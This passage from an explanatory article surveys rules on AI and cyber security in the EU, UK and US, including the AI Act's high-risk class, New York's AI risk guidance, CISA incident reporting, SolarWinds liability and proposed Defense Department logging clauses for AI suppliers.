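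The EU's AI Act could apply to some agents. It classifies systems mainly by their use, so an AI system that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity would count as high-risk. Crowell & Moring writes that the high-risk class also includes highly autonomous agents, but autonomy alone is not enough. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the current timetable may differ. In the same month, the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend the 2018 duties to IT contractors, data centres and critical suppliers.

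The United States has no single law covering both AI and cyber security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?* The cyber security framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, but defence contractors must meet set security standards. The paper also describes 2025 guidance from New York's financial regulator that requires financial institutions to evaluate the risks of AI models, confirm where training data came from and assess vendors' AI controls. A separate order from the state's Public Service Commission requires utilities to report their AI use. A 2022 law directs CISA to make infrastructure operators report major incidents within 72 hours, but the duty depends on a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one.

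Holding a supplier responsible after an attack can also be difficult. In 2020, attackers used an update from the software company SolarWinds to break into more than 200 organisations, including US government departments. The US financial regulator brought a case against the company and later dropped it, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

Some of the voluntary advice may become binding through government contracts. Crowell & Moring expects the May guidance to influence mandatory security requirements for AI that the US Department of Defense buys. A separate proposed contract clause would make AI suppliers keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data. That would give investigators a better chance of tracing a break-in to a particular component.
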